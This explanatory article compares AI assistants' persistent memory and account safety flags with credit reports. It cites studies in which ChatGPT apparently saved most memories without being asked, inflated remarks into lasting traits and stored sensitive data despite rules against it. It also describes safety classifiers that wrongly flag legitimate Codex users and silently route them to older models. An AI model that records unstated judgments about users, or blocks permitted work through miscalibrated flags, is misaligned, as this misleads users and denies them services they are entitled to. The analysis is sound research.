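# User reputation profiles in AI assistants with persistent memory

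## What a user reputation profile is, and what it has in common with a credit file

A user reputation profile is the set of stored records about a person's conduct or character that can change how an AI assistant, or the company that runs it, treats that person later. Early versions of assistants such as ChatGPT kept nothing between conversations, but current ones have persistent memory, which lets them use information from one session in later ones. The companies that run them also keep their own records on each account, some of them for safety. The credit file is the obvious comparison because lenders, insurers and landlords have judged people by similar files for more than a century, and courts and researchers have had decades to identify their problems. The likeness is partial, though, and in places misleading.

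### A profile extracted from ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. A month later the software developer Simon Willison, in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), showed what the feature had collected about him. He had asked ChatGPT to copy out, word for word, the text under four headings in its system prompt, which is the text the software gives the model before the user's first message.

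The copy, which he posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as simonw (2025), has 39 numbered entries. Ten concern how he likes his answers, and five summarise what he has talked about since 2024. Another twelve give facts and traits, such as that he lives in Half Moon Bay, California, is fond of pelicans and is "highly analytical". The last twelve, under "User Interaction Metadata", are statistics such as the age of his account and the average length of his messages. One of these sorts his most recent 121 messages by topic and also grades 30 of them (25%) as "good interaction quality" and nine (7%) as "bad interaction quality", with the other 82 left ungraded.

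OpenAI has not explained publicly what the two grades mean or what it uses them for, but there are some clues in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that a team of OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming published later in 2025. The team used a language model to classify users' messages. Deming writes in his newsletter, forklightning, that they classified messages by the user's level of satisfaction, among other things, and that their topic classifier was a modified version of one OpenAI's researchers already used internally. The study's list of topics, reproduced in cipherself's *openai-classifier-prompts* (2025), includes "create_an_image" and "creative_ideation". Both labels appear verbatim in Willison's profile. According to Solveo's summary of the study, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the researchers inferred satisfaction from the user's next message and labelled each interaction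 good, bad or unknown.

If Willison's grades came from a related tool, a "bad" message would be one that ChatGPT answered poorly, not one where he behaved badly, and the 82 ungraded messages would be the unknowns. This is a guess based on matching labels, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The measure would also be unreliable. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study's methods, human raters who judged interaction quality had a kappa agreement score of only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model receives only the entry, which doesn't specify whether the grades are for the user or the answers.

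The specimen should also be treated with some caution because it is a language model's copy of its own instructions, and such copies can contain inventions. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports the same four sections in his own account, so the general layout is probably right. But Rehberger also caught ChatGPT moving items from one section into another as it copied. His test account had a topic count but no quality grades. Its statistics came with a notice that they "may be imprecise", and Willison's copy contains an impossible figure, listing him as active on two days in a one-day period. OpenAI has since introduced a design built around a continually updated summary. It is not publicly known whether that design keeps the grades.

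### Memory, usage statistics and safety records

Willison's profile contains two kinds of record, memory for personalization and usage statistics. It contains no safety records, which providers keep apart from both.

Memory for personalization consists of memory entries, each a stored statement about the user. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories" from "chat history", the insights that ChatGPT gathers from past conversations. Some entries repeat what the user said, while others are inferences that the system drew and the user never stated. Both kinds are notes, and storing them does not change the model itself. The lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that such notes typically sit in storage that a company can search, much like a conventional database of personal information. The comparison with a credit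 file holds up well here, because both contain separate entries that someone could in principle read, correct or delete.

Most entries in these profiles are mundane. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 entries from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT data, and found that about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found psychological information in 52% of 2,050 entries from 80 users. But its definition includes desires and intentions, so a plain preference can count as psychological, and the two results are closer than they look. Both studies used a language model to label the entries, and Garimella calls his analysis a first pass. The figures still show that some entries go well beyond preferences. One quoted in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* attributes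 to the user "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

Usage statistics come from counting and classifying activity, rather than from users stating them in conversation. Willison's list has the share of his chats that went to each model, the number of days he had been active, his local hour of the day, and the quality grades. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a Center for Democracy & Technology brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025), describes a related technique called user modelling, in which a provider summarises patterns of behaviour to predict a person's preferences or future actions. Sampson and Bogen warn that it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a summary emphasises, let alone to give users control over them.

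Safety records exist to protect the user, other people or the provider. An account flag is a mark that an automated safety system sets on an account because of its activity. A safety summary is OpenAI's short, time-limited note on earlier conversations that raised a safety concern. A provider may also attach a predicted category to an account, such as an estimate that its holder is a minor. Users have less control over these records than over memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, in rare cases where the danger is high, the company's systems may still use a user's context for safety and security after the user has turned Memory off. The same exception applies to temporary chats, which otherwise create no memories.

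### When a record becomes a reputation

A stored record can usefully be called reputation only when it describes a person's conduct or character, lasts beyond the occasion that produced it, and changes how someone treats the person afterwards. Much stored information does not meet all three conditions.

Willison's local hour does not qualify, because it is out of date within sixty minutes. His home town lasts, and it changed the responses he got. When he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign that he had not requested. He also had to rerun a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph had been taken, because it could already tell his location from earlier chats. But where he lives is not a fact about his conduct or character. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a stored detail can change a later answer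 without the user asking for or expecting it.

"Highly analytical" describes character, and it is in the same block of text as the home town, so it could influence answers in the same way. Experiments would have to show whether such an entry changes the answers, and by how much. The quality grades are harder to classify. They last for some time and look like a judgment of the user's conduct, but they may be a judgment of ChatGPT, and no one has shown that they affect anything. An account flag is the clearest case, because a safety system sets it in response to something the user did, and it is meant to affect how the account is treated later.

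The reputation profile is whichever parts of the memory, the statistics and the safety records pass the test, rather than a single document that the provider keeps under that name. For most users, those parts are probably a small share of what the provider stores.

### How credit and tenant-screening reports are made

A credit file is built from information that lenders and other businesses, called furnishers, supply about their customers. A bank that has issued a credit card, for example, sends an update, usually every month, with the cardholder's name and address, the balance, and whether the last payment arrived on time. The update goes to a reporting agency, a company that collects information on people to supply reports to others. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate this business in the United States. The agency matches the update to a person and adds it to that person's file.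 When the person applies for a car loan, the lender buys a report, which is a snapshot of the file, commonly with a score calculated from it, before making a decision. If the lender refuses the loan or offers worse terms based on the report, that decision is called an adverse action.

Tenant-screening reports are produced in a similar way, but often without a standing file on the applicant. A landlord gives a screening company the applicant's name, date of birth and perhaps a Social Security number. The company searches court records for eviction cases and criminal convictions, usually adds credit information from one of the big agencies, and combines the results. The most damaging entry may therefore come from a court that recorded the case for its own purposes and plays no part in deciding whether the defendant is the applicant. Many companies add a score or a recommendation, so a landlord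 can accept or turn down an applicant without studying the underlying records.

With both credit files and user reputation profiles, one party records an event, another compiles the report, and a third makes the decision, often knowing nothing about the event except what the report contains.

### Why Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The files that led to regulation were more personal than a modern credit report. The Retail Credit Company, founded in Atlanta in 1899 and renamed Equifax in 1975, sold reports on individuals to insurers, employers and lenders. Its inspectors asked neighbours and acquaintances about a person's drinking, home life, morals and local reputation. By the 1960s the company had files on millions of people, most of whom had no practical way to see them. Hearings in Congress drew public attention to the practice, especially because the industry was starting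 to move its paper files onto computers. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970.

The Act still bears the marks of that history. It did not ban the interviews. The U.S. Code has a separate category, the "investigative consumer report", for reports that draw on personal interviews with a person's neighbours, friends or associates. And the general definition of a consumer report reaches far past debts. To qualify, a report must meet three conditions:

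- A consumer reporting agency communicates the information, in writing, orally or in any other way.
- The information bears on the person's credit or on the person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living".
- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it, at least in part, to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things that the Act lists.

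The condition about subject matter is so broad that much of Willison's profile would meet it. His taste for theatrical pelicans, for example, is a personal characteristic. The other two conditions are much narrower. Under the Act, an agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee or as a cooperative, in order to provide reports to third parties. The Act also excludes a report that contains only a firm's own transactions or experiences with the person, so a shop does not issue a consumer report merely by describing how its own customer has paid. Whether the Act applies to assistants therefore depends much more on who receives the record, and for what purpose, than on how intimate it is.

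### Where the comparison is weak

A user reputation profile largely lacks the chain of separate parties behind a credit file. OpenAI's systems write the entry about a ChatGPT user, OpenAI stores it, and OpenAI's model uses it to answer the same user. This removes some familiar sources of error, such as a lender's update that ends up in a stranger's file because two people share a name. It also removes a check on accuracy, because a lender who buys a report has at least some reason to care whether the agency got it right and can switch agencies, while a provider that relies on its own notes has no outside supplier to complain to. Some separation remains, since ChatGPT's memory can now draw on connected apps such as Gmail, which contain many statements by other people.

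Credit reports and memory entries also serve different purposes. A credit report supports a decision about someone, and both sides know it. A memory entry is mainly meant to save the user from repeating things. Its effect on how the user is treated is mostly incidental, and usually mild or welcome. Safety records are much closer to credit reports because they are kept to support decisions about the account.

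A ChatGPT user has more control over deletion than a borrower, who can dispute a wrong entry but cannot have a true one removed merely because it is damaging. The user can remove a saved memory for any reason, type a correction into the memory summary (the readable overview that OpenAI shows the user), or delete the remembered information and turn the feature off. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details, that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. These controls cover personalization, so they are least useful for safety records, which a person might most want to control.

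The content of an assistant's memory resembles a credit file from the 1960s more than a modern one. A modern credit file consists mainly of accounts, dates and balances, while an assistant's memory is prose about habits, worries, tastes and temperament, some of it inferred. Unlike in the 1960s, the user supplies most of the material and no inspector questions the neighbours. Information about other people still gets in. Garimella found identifying information about someone other than the user in 703 entries across 205 users, including co-workers' opinions and the behaviour of former partners. Those people cannot see the entries or ask for their removal, but as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no system collects the remarks under their names and uses them in decisions about them.

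The largest difference is that assistant providers have no publicly known shared bureau for records about their users. A credit file matters because many lenders contribute to it and consult it, so a default at one bank is visible to the next. Someone whom one assistant provider has flagged can open an account with a competitor and start with an empty record, which a borrower in default cannot do. A good record doesn't transfer either. Willison's OpenAI account was 237 weeks old when he extracted his profile, but he was already spending more of his time with Claude, a rival assistant from Anthropic, where that history wouldn't count unless he carried it over himself.

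## How assistants turn conversations into a lasting record

A memory entry often begins as a remark the user made while asking for something else. For example, a hypothetical user, Maya, might ask an assistant to make a text message to her landlord more polite and add, "I'm late with the rent again." The assistant may later have a lasting record that Maya has trouble paying her bills, although she only wanted help with the message.

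### From a remark to an entry

When Maya's message arrives, the model reads it along with the rest of the conversation and the provider's instructions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's original memory design, which it calls saved memories, in April 2024. In this design, the model that writes the reply also decides whether to save anything. It uses a tool named "bio" to store, update and delete entries. To save something, the model sends the tool a sentence, which becomes the entry.

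The model has to judge what to save. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on how the feature developed, saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a coming trip. The model also had written rules, summarised by Dash and colleagues, to keep information that would be useful across conversations and leave out trivial or short-lived facts, overly personal details and, unless the user asked, sensitive data. Maya's remark is hard to classify under those rules. One late payment is a short-lived fact, but "again" suggests a pattern, which might be useful the next time she wants help with a budget. Most messages lead to no entry. Even in the 1,058 conversations Dash and colleagues examined, each of which had produced at least one entry, only about 9% of the users' messages led to one.

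If the model does save the remark, it would typically write a short entry in the third person and present tense, such as "User is often late paying rent". This entry would differ from what Maya said. It would change "again" to "often", give no indication of when she said it, and leave out the text message to the landlord, which was her only reason for mentioning the late rent.

Real entries show similar changes. One participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but is not what the person said. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) gives more serious examples, in which ChatGPT turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting traits. One entry described a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". Zaman and Hoque had a model replace identifying details in these examples.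 They do not report how often symptoms became traits, so the examples don't show that the problem is common.

Assistants also store details of users' money troubles. Garimella found a memory entry in Portuguese about a user's missed mortgage payments, including the due dates and the threat of foreclosure. A lender would report the same events to a credit reporting agency as monthly balances and payment statuses. A memory entry has no fixed fields, so the model can write "often late" without giving the months.

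### Rewriting in the background

In the 2024 design, Maya's entry would stay the same until she or the model changed it. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become wrong or irrelevant over time. The April 2025 update behind Willison's profile added a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from many conversations. At that stage, dreaming only supplemented the saved entries because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to use alone.

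Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported that an improved version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3, arrived on 4 June 2026. Paying users in the United States received it first, with free users to follow. Extending it to free users became practical after OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now builds a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a bulleted list of facts.

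Background synthesis can combine remarks that the user never connected. Suppose Maya has also asked how to merge two credit card debts and, in another chat, whether she should buy a used car on credit for a new job. A process that reads all three conversations could write, "Maya struggles with money and tends to fall behind on bills." The system would then keep a conclusion about her character that she never stated, based partly on her remark about the rent.

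The same process can also correct a record. In OpenAI's example, the system changes an entry about a planned trip to Singapore to the past tense once the trip is over. It can work this out from the calendar because a trip has a known end. A late rent payment has no known end, so the system has no evidence that Maya has caught up unless she mentions it, and people seldom tell a chatbot that they have paid the rent on time.

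OpenAI compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory on its own tests. To measure recall, it used prompts that depended on a fact about the user, such as which camera they owned, and gave credit for answers that used the fact correctly. The success rate rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with Dreaming V3, according to The Decoder. The score for following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On prompts where the right answer changes over time, the success rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

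These are large gains, but the tests reward a system for using what it has stored. As OpenAI describes them, none of the three checks whether a profile contains statements the user never made or would reject. An assistant that remembered Maya as bad with money, and advised her accordingly, could still score well.

Open-source agents have similar processes, and outsiders can read their code. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects, most of them AI companions or personal assistants, without running them. OpenClaw, one of the assistants, has an optional job, also named dreaming, that merges recently recalled notes into a durable memory file without notifying the user. Another, Sentient, waits until the user is idle, then reconciles duplicate records and resolves contradictions. Feng and colleagues point out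 that the user may later notice the assistant responding differently and get no explanation.

### Placing the record in a later conversation

A stored sentence affects an answer only when software puts it into the model's context, the text the model works from when it replies. Some systems add a profile to every new conversation. Others search their records for entries that seem relevant, so an entry can go unused for months.

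OpenAI demonstrates this step with a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT recommends restaurants with reservations over crowded food halls on the first night because "you dislike cramped solo seating". Later, in a reply about hotels, it calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict", which is also a small judgment of the person. The user mentioned neither point in the request.

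Months after the text to her landlord, Maya might ask whether she can afford a bigger flat. If her profile is in the context, the model processes her question along with the claim that she tends to fall behind on bills. The resulting caution could be useful or unwarranted. The context may not be enough to determine which, because it contains the conclusion but perhaps not the three conversations behind it.

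### How the designs compare

The main differences are in when a system writes and what kind of text it keeps.

| Design | When the system writes | What the record looks like |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories (2024) | During the conversation | A list of short entries |
| ChatGPT with the first version of dreaming (2025) | During the conversation and in the background | The same list, plus material from the chat history |
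| ChatGPT with Dreaming V3 (June 2026) | In the background | A prose profile with categories such as work and travel |
| Claude's topic files (August 2026) | During the conversation | Short files, each on one topic |
| Letta Code (open source) | During the conversation, with an optional reflection step | Markdown text files |

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, summarised a user's conversations and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. The version Anthropic introduced in August 2026 adds topics while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Maya's remark might end up in a file about her housing, where she would have a fair chance of finding it. The files are also available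 in Claude Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks, so Claude could have her remark in context when it drafts a document for her employer.

Deleting a conversation also removed its content from the summary in Claude's older memory design, but entries in the new design remain until the user deletes them separately, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains.

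Claude also has explicit rules about what to leave out. By default, it does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. Users can allow it to store these, and Claude then shows a notice each time it does. Claude does not store government ID numbers, financial account numbers, immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks it to.

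The exclusion of criminal history is the most interesting to compare with tenant screening, where a conviction is among the most damaging things a report can contain. Maya could not get Claude to remember a conviction even if she wanted to. Late rent is on neither list, although missed payments are the core of a credit file. Claude might treat it as one of the "other similar areas" that Anthropic mentions alongside health and religion, but the rule is unclear on this. The exclusion also covers only memory, so a conversation about an arrest would stay in the user's chat history, which Claude can search on paid plans when the user asks.

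Anthropic writes that it evaluates memory for safety, but it doesn't give results showing how reliably Claude follows these rules. ChatGPT's record is a reason for some caution. OpenAI stated in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively, yet Dash and colleagues classified 7% of the entries they studied as special-category data, the European Union's legal term for details such as health, religion and sexuality. More than half of their participants had at least one such entry. Feng and colleagues distinguish limits enforced by program code from limits that are only written into the model's prompt. The second kind works only as long as the model complies, and a user can't tell from the conversation which kind applies.

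The owner of an open agent can inspect its memory. Letta Code, a framework for agents that do programming and other tasks, keeps its memory in plain-text Markdown files. The agent can edit these files, and the software copies the saved text into later prompts. The default template for the user's profile has space for the person's motivations and frustrations, so even a programming assistant is set up to describe its user's character. Anyone who installs it can read and rewrite the template.

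### What ChatGPT kept about its users

The best evidence about what ends up in memory comes from people who exported their ChatGPT data and donated it to researchers. Dash and colleagues worked with 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. The researchers searched the exports for the confirmation that the bio tool gives after an update, then traced it back to the text of the entry and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, which belonged to 65 of the 80 participants.

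Only 84 of those entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user appeared to ask for one. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Their headline figure, that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories "unilaterally", therefore counts every memory for which this search found no request. The search would have missed requests worded differently, and some matches may have been false, since people also use "save" when they talk about files or money.

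Other researchers got similar results with different methods. Garimella used GPT-5 to label his 12,112 entries and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. Zaman and Hoque appear to have studied the same 766 people, who came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for request phrases in four languages, allowing for misspellings, and found them in 4.64% of entries. The two rates differ almost eightfold on what is probably the same population, so the method matters a lot. Still, all three analyses imply that users asked for fewer than one entry in twenty. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's description of a feature that relied on strong cues, and it contradicts The Decoder's description of the original feature as saving only what users explicitly told it to save.

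Users may welcome entries they didn't request. Most people would rather not have to tell an assistant to remember that they like short answers. How much the lack of a request matters depends on what the entries contain, and the studies rely on language models to label that content.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every entry for personal data, using the definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It found personal data in 28% of them. That figure is rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time on average. It may also be too low as a legal estimate. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which, read literally, covers nearly every entry in a named user's account.

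The labelling behind the 52% figure for psychological content is more reliable. GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs, and then checked its own answers in a second pass. It agreed with the human annotators 93% of the time. But desires, which include plain preferences, appear in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appear in 14% and beliefs in 11%, or roughly 7% and 6% of all entries. Some of those would look out of place in any modern credit file, such as one about a user who "has been feeling lonely at times". Others are harmless, such as ChatGPT's record that one user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas.

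Garimella's larger collection gives a better idea of the rare, serious cases. His model put 84 entries, or 0.7%, from 46 people into a highly sensitive group that included mental-health crises, addiction, domestic violence and financial distress. Elsewhere he found lists of psychiatric drugs with exact doses, and a database username and password that a student had typed while asking for homework help.

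Garimella also used a model to analyze each person's entries together, for the 577 users who had at least three. The model classified 78 of them (13.5%) as relying on ChatGPT for financial advice and 46 (8%) as using it for mental-health support to the point of dependency. Some of these classifications are surely wrong, since they were based only on short notes. But Garimella's whole analysis took a few hours and cost less than ten dollars in model fees, which shows how easily someone with access to the entries could turn them into judgments of character.

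Labels from a model can look more precise than they are. Zaman and Hoque report that a model labeled 41% of the memory records in their study as disclosing health information. The same model gave 82% of the records its lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for records with no personal health data, so the two figures can't both be right. About 3.6% of conversations and the same share of memory records fell into the two highest risk levels, which doesn't support Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory disproportionately retains the most dangerous health details.

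All of these studies describe the saved-memory design. By September 2026, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, OpenAI's data exports no longer contained memory entries, so outsiders cannot repeat the method on Dreaming V3. The nearest substitute is an experiment by Dash and colleagues, who taught an open-weight model to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and had it write an entry for thousands of messages, including many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. However, the researchers had first removed most of the messages without personal details, which would raise both figures. The experiment therefore suggests that a system that keeps more would collect many more personal facts, but it is weak evidence that the typical entry would be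 more intimate.

### What the user said and what the system concluded

Designers have some choice about whether an assistant's own conclusions about a user enter its memory. Feng and colleagues found clear examples of both approaches.

GAIA, an open-source assistant, has instructions to treat only the user's statements as evidence about the user, not its own claims, so that it does not record its guesses as facts. The instructions also separate durable facts from temporary states, which expire. Miru, an open-source companion app, stores the impressions that its model forms from the dialogue, including the user's habits and emotional triggers. If a user named Maya said she was behind on her rent in May, GAIA might record that and let the note expire, while Miru might record that she gets anxious when she talks about money.

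The companions in the study stored such conclusions more often than the assistants did, but the division was not strict. N.E.K.O, a companion, has a processing path that skips stretches of conversation in which the user said nothing, and its summaries preserve the user's corrections. These findings describe the instructions in the code and prompts. Feng and colleagues did not run the software, so they can't show how well GAIA's model follows its instructions.

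They also could not inspect commercial products, so the best available estimate for ChatGPT comes from Dash and colleagues' study of where entries came from. Its most reassuring result is that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". That figure is the average share of words in each entry that also appeared in the user's history, not the share of entries that were accurate. For example, an entry reading "User is never late with the rent" would share more words with Maya's remark than "User is often late paying rent" does.

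The overlap also depends heavily on what counts as the user's history. It was 47% when the researchers compared an entry only with the message that triggered it, and 63% when they used all the user's messages from the conversation. It reached 84% only after they added memory entries that ChatGPT itself had written, including those from earlier conversations.

A separate test better distinguished what users had stated from what ChatGPT had concluded. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the same full history. It classed 77% of the entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some ratings were too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o did not have. But participants had also held their original conversations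 with GPT-4o, so it may have been more likely to accept the same leaps.

If the ratings are roughly right, most of ChatGPT's saved entries recorded what people said, and about a fifth went beyond that. These could matter more than their number suggests, because old entries can feed into new ones. Dash and colleagues suspect that this happens, because the overlap rose sharply once they included memories from past conversations. GAIA's rule against using the assistant's own claims as evidence is meant to prevent it. Without such a rule, an assistant could guess that Maya is "often late" and, a few weeks later, use that guess as evidence for the entry that she is bad with money.

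## Safety flags and predicted categories attached to an account

Safety records, unlike memory entries, are meant to change how a provider treats an account. OpenAI has described in some detail three systems that produce them. One estimates whether the user is a minor, another looks for risky work in cybersecurity or biology, and a third stores notes on conversations that suggest a danger of suicide or violence.

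### Age prediction

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The model can classify an account as a teenager's even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. It can also change its estimate later, so an adult can lose adult status after using ChatGPT normally for months.

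ChatGPT users can see the age category assigned to their account in their settings, but they cannot edit it. An account in the under-18 category moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which has no ads, limits some features and reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play and extreme dieting advice.

An adult whom OpenAI has wrongly classified as a minor can correct this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only age information, such as a date of birth. Once Persona has confirmed the user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. However, the user has to give personal information to another company to fix OpenAI's mistake. Users can also email OpenAI to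 object to the use of their data for age prediction.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported in early 2026 that adults, including paying subscribers, had been wrongly placed in the teen version. The article relies on users' posts and gives no count. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers might all make this error more likely. For example, a teacher who plans lessons late at night on a new account might be classified as a teenager. These factors fit the signals OpenAI lists, but OpenAI has not explained how the model weighs them.

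OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither its launch post nor its help page gives an error rate. Even a fairly accurate model could misclassify many adults, because most users are probably adults. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the model correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It would then put 135 accounts in the teen version, and 45 of those, a third, would belong to adults. The real proportion depends on the share of accounts that belong to minors, the share of minors the model catches, and the share of adults it wrongly flags.

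Some of the errors are also deliberate, because OpenAI chooses the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age. This is easy to defend if the alternative is exposing a 14-year-old to sexual role play and a misclassified adult only has to send a selfie, but harder to defend to adults who don't want to send anyone a selfie and must therefore accept a teenager's version of the product.

The system infers a user's age category partly from their conduct, although the category is not, strictly speaking, a judgment of conduct or character. The user may not know which habits the system used.

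### Cybersecurity and biology checks

Security requests are hard to judge individually because a company's hired tester and a criminal may send identical requests for help finding a weakness in a server. OpenAI therefore also considers the account's other activity.

OpenAI introduced these checks in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. This was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March, automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. Owners of affected accounts could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI wrote that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level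 ones "in most cases".

OpenAI was still using account-level checks in June. It described two triggers for additional checks on GPT-5.6 in Codex and the API, which developers use to build the company's models into their own products. These were the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that automated systems flagged as potentially risky. The second trigger could lead to checks on every request from the account to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI added that once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex could affect requests there, and vice versa. A programmer who had used Codex to test her employer's firewall might then wait longer for ChatGPT to answer an unrelated question.

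For most harmless requests, the consequence is a delay. If the check fails, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. The user can also retry with a faster, less capable model without this check. OpenAI stresses that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation, so an account can get slower responses without anyone concluding that its owner did something wrong.

The main way to get the checks lifted is to wait. They stop when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period ends, but new activity that looks risky can extend the period. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but does not immediately lift the checks. Users whose legitimate requests keep failing can write to OpenAI support.

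A high volume of cybersecurity requests is a sensible signal of misuse, since an attacker may need many attempts. But security professionals also make many such requests in their normal work, so the users most likely to trigger the account-level checks by mistake are the defenders OpenAI most wants to help.

The API has harsher consequences, and they can reach people who have never had an OpenAI account. A developer can send a "safety identifier" with each request, a stable code for one end user of its app. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds. If the developer doesn't send identifiers, its whole organisation may lose access, but if it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A developer who needs access back before the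 seven-day suspension ends can contact support.

The biology and chemistry rules are stricter for individuals. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email, and it loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. For an individual end user, a milder first step is to hold back the response while a further check runs. If OpenAI has high confidence that the user violated its policies, it blocks the identifier from its models and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A mistaken block could therefore shut a student out of a tutoring app indefinitely. OpenAI may have reasons to be less forgiving about biological weapons than about hacking, but a high-confidence classification can still be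 wrong, and an irreversible penalty makes each error more harmful.

### Codex users flagged by mistake

In its Codex documentation from March, OpenAI acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but a share of traffic doesn't show how many people were affected or how many of them were innocent.

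Some users ran into the problem soon after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. In a discussion titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber wrote that Codex had become slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. A later commenter reported that the switch happened again even after identity verification. Another commenter at the time blamed a bug in OpenAI's systems that wrongly flagged users as suspicious, and believed the company had already fixed it.

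The log is good evidence that the older model answered, but it doesn't show why. The claim that users got no notice is plausible, because OpenAI acknowledged that only a test version of one Codex program displayed a message at first, with the others to follow. A participant in the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread on OpenAI's developer forum alleged that the company was using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take the model away from people who already had it. The participant offered no evidence of this motive, and a poorly calibrated classifier would explain the same events.

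Warnings about "cyber abuse" have produced similar complaints. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, the developer sergeykomlev alleges that he received one about a day after Codex helped him write an ordinary tool for exporting customer accounts from his company's own software. He says he appealed and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or the rule involved. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI calls his suggestion of clearer explanations useful but gives no timeline. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* also complains that the warning did not name the activity behind it. Both users may be right that they did nothing wrong, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish its side of individual cases.

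### Verification as a good reputation

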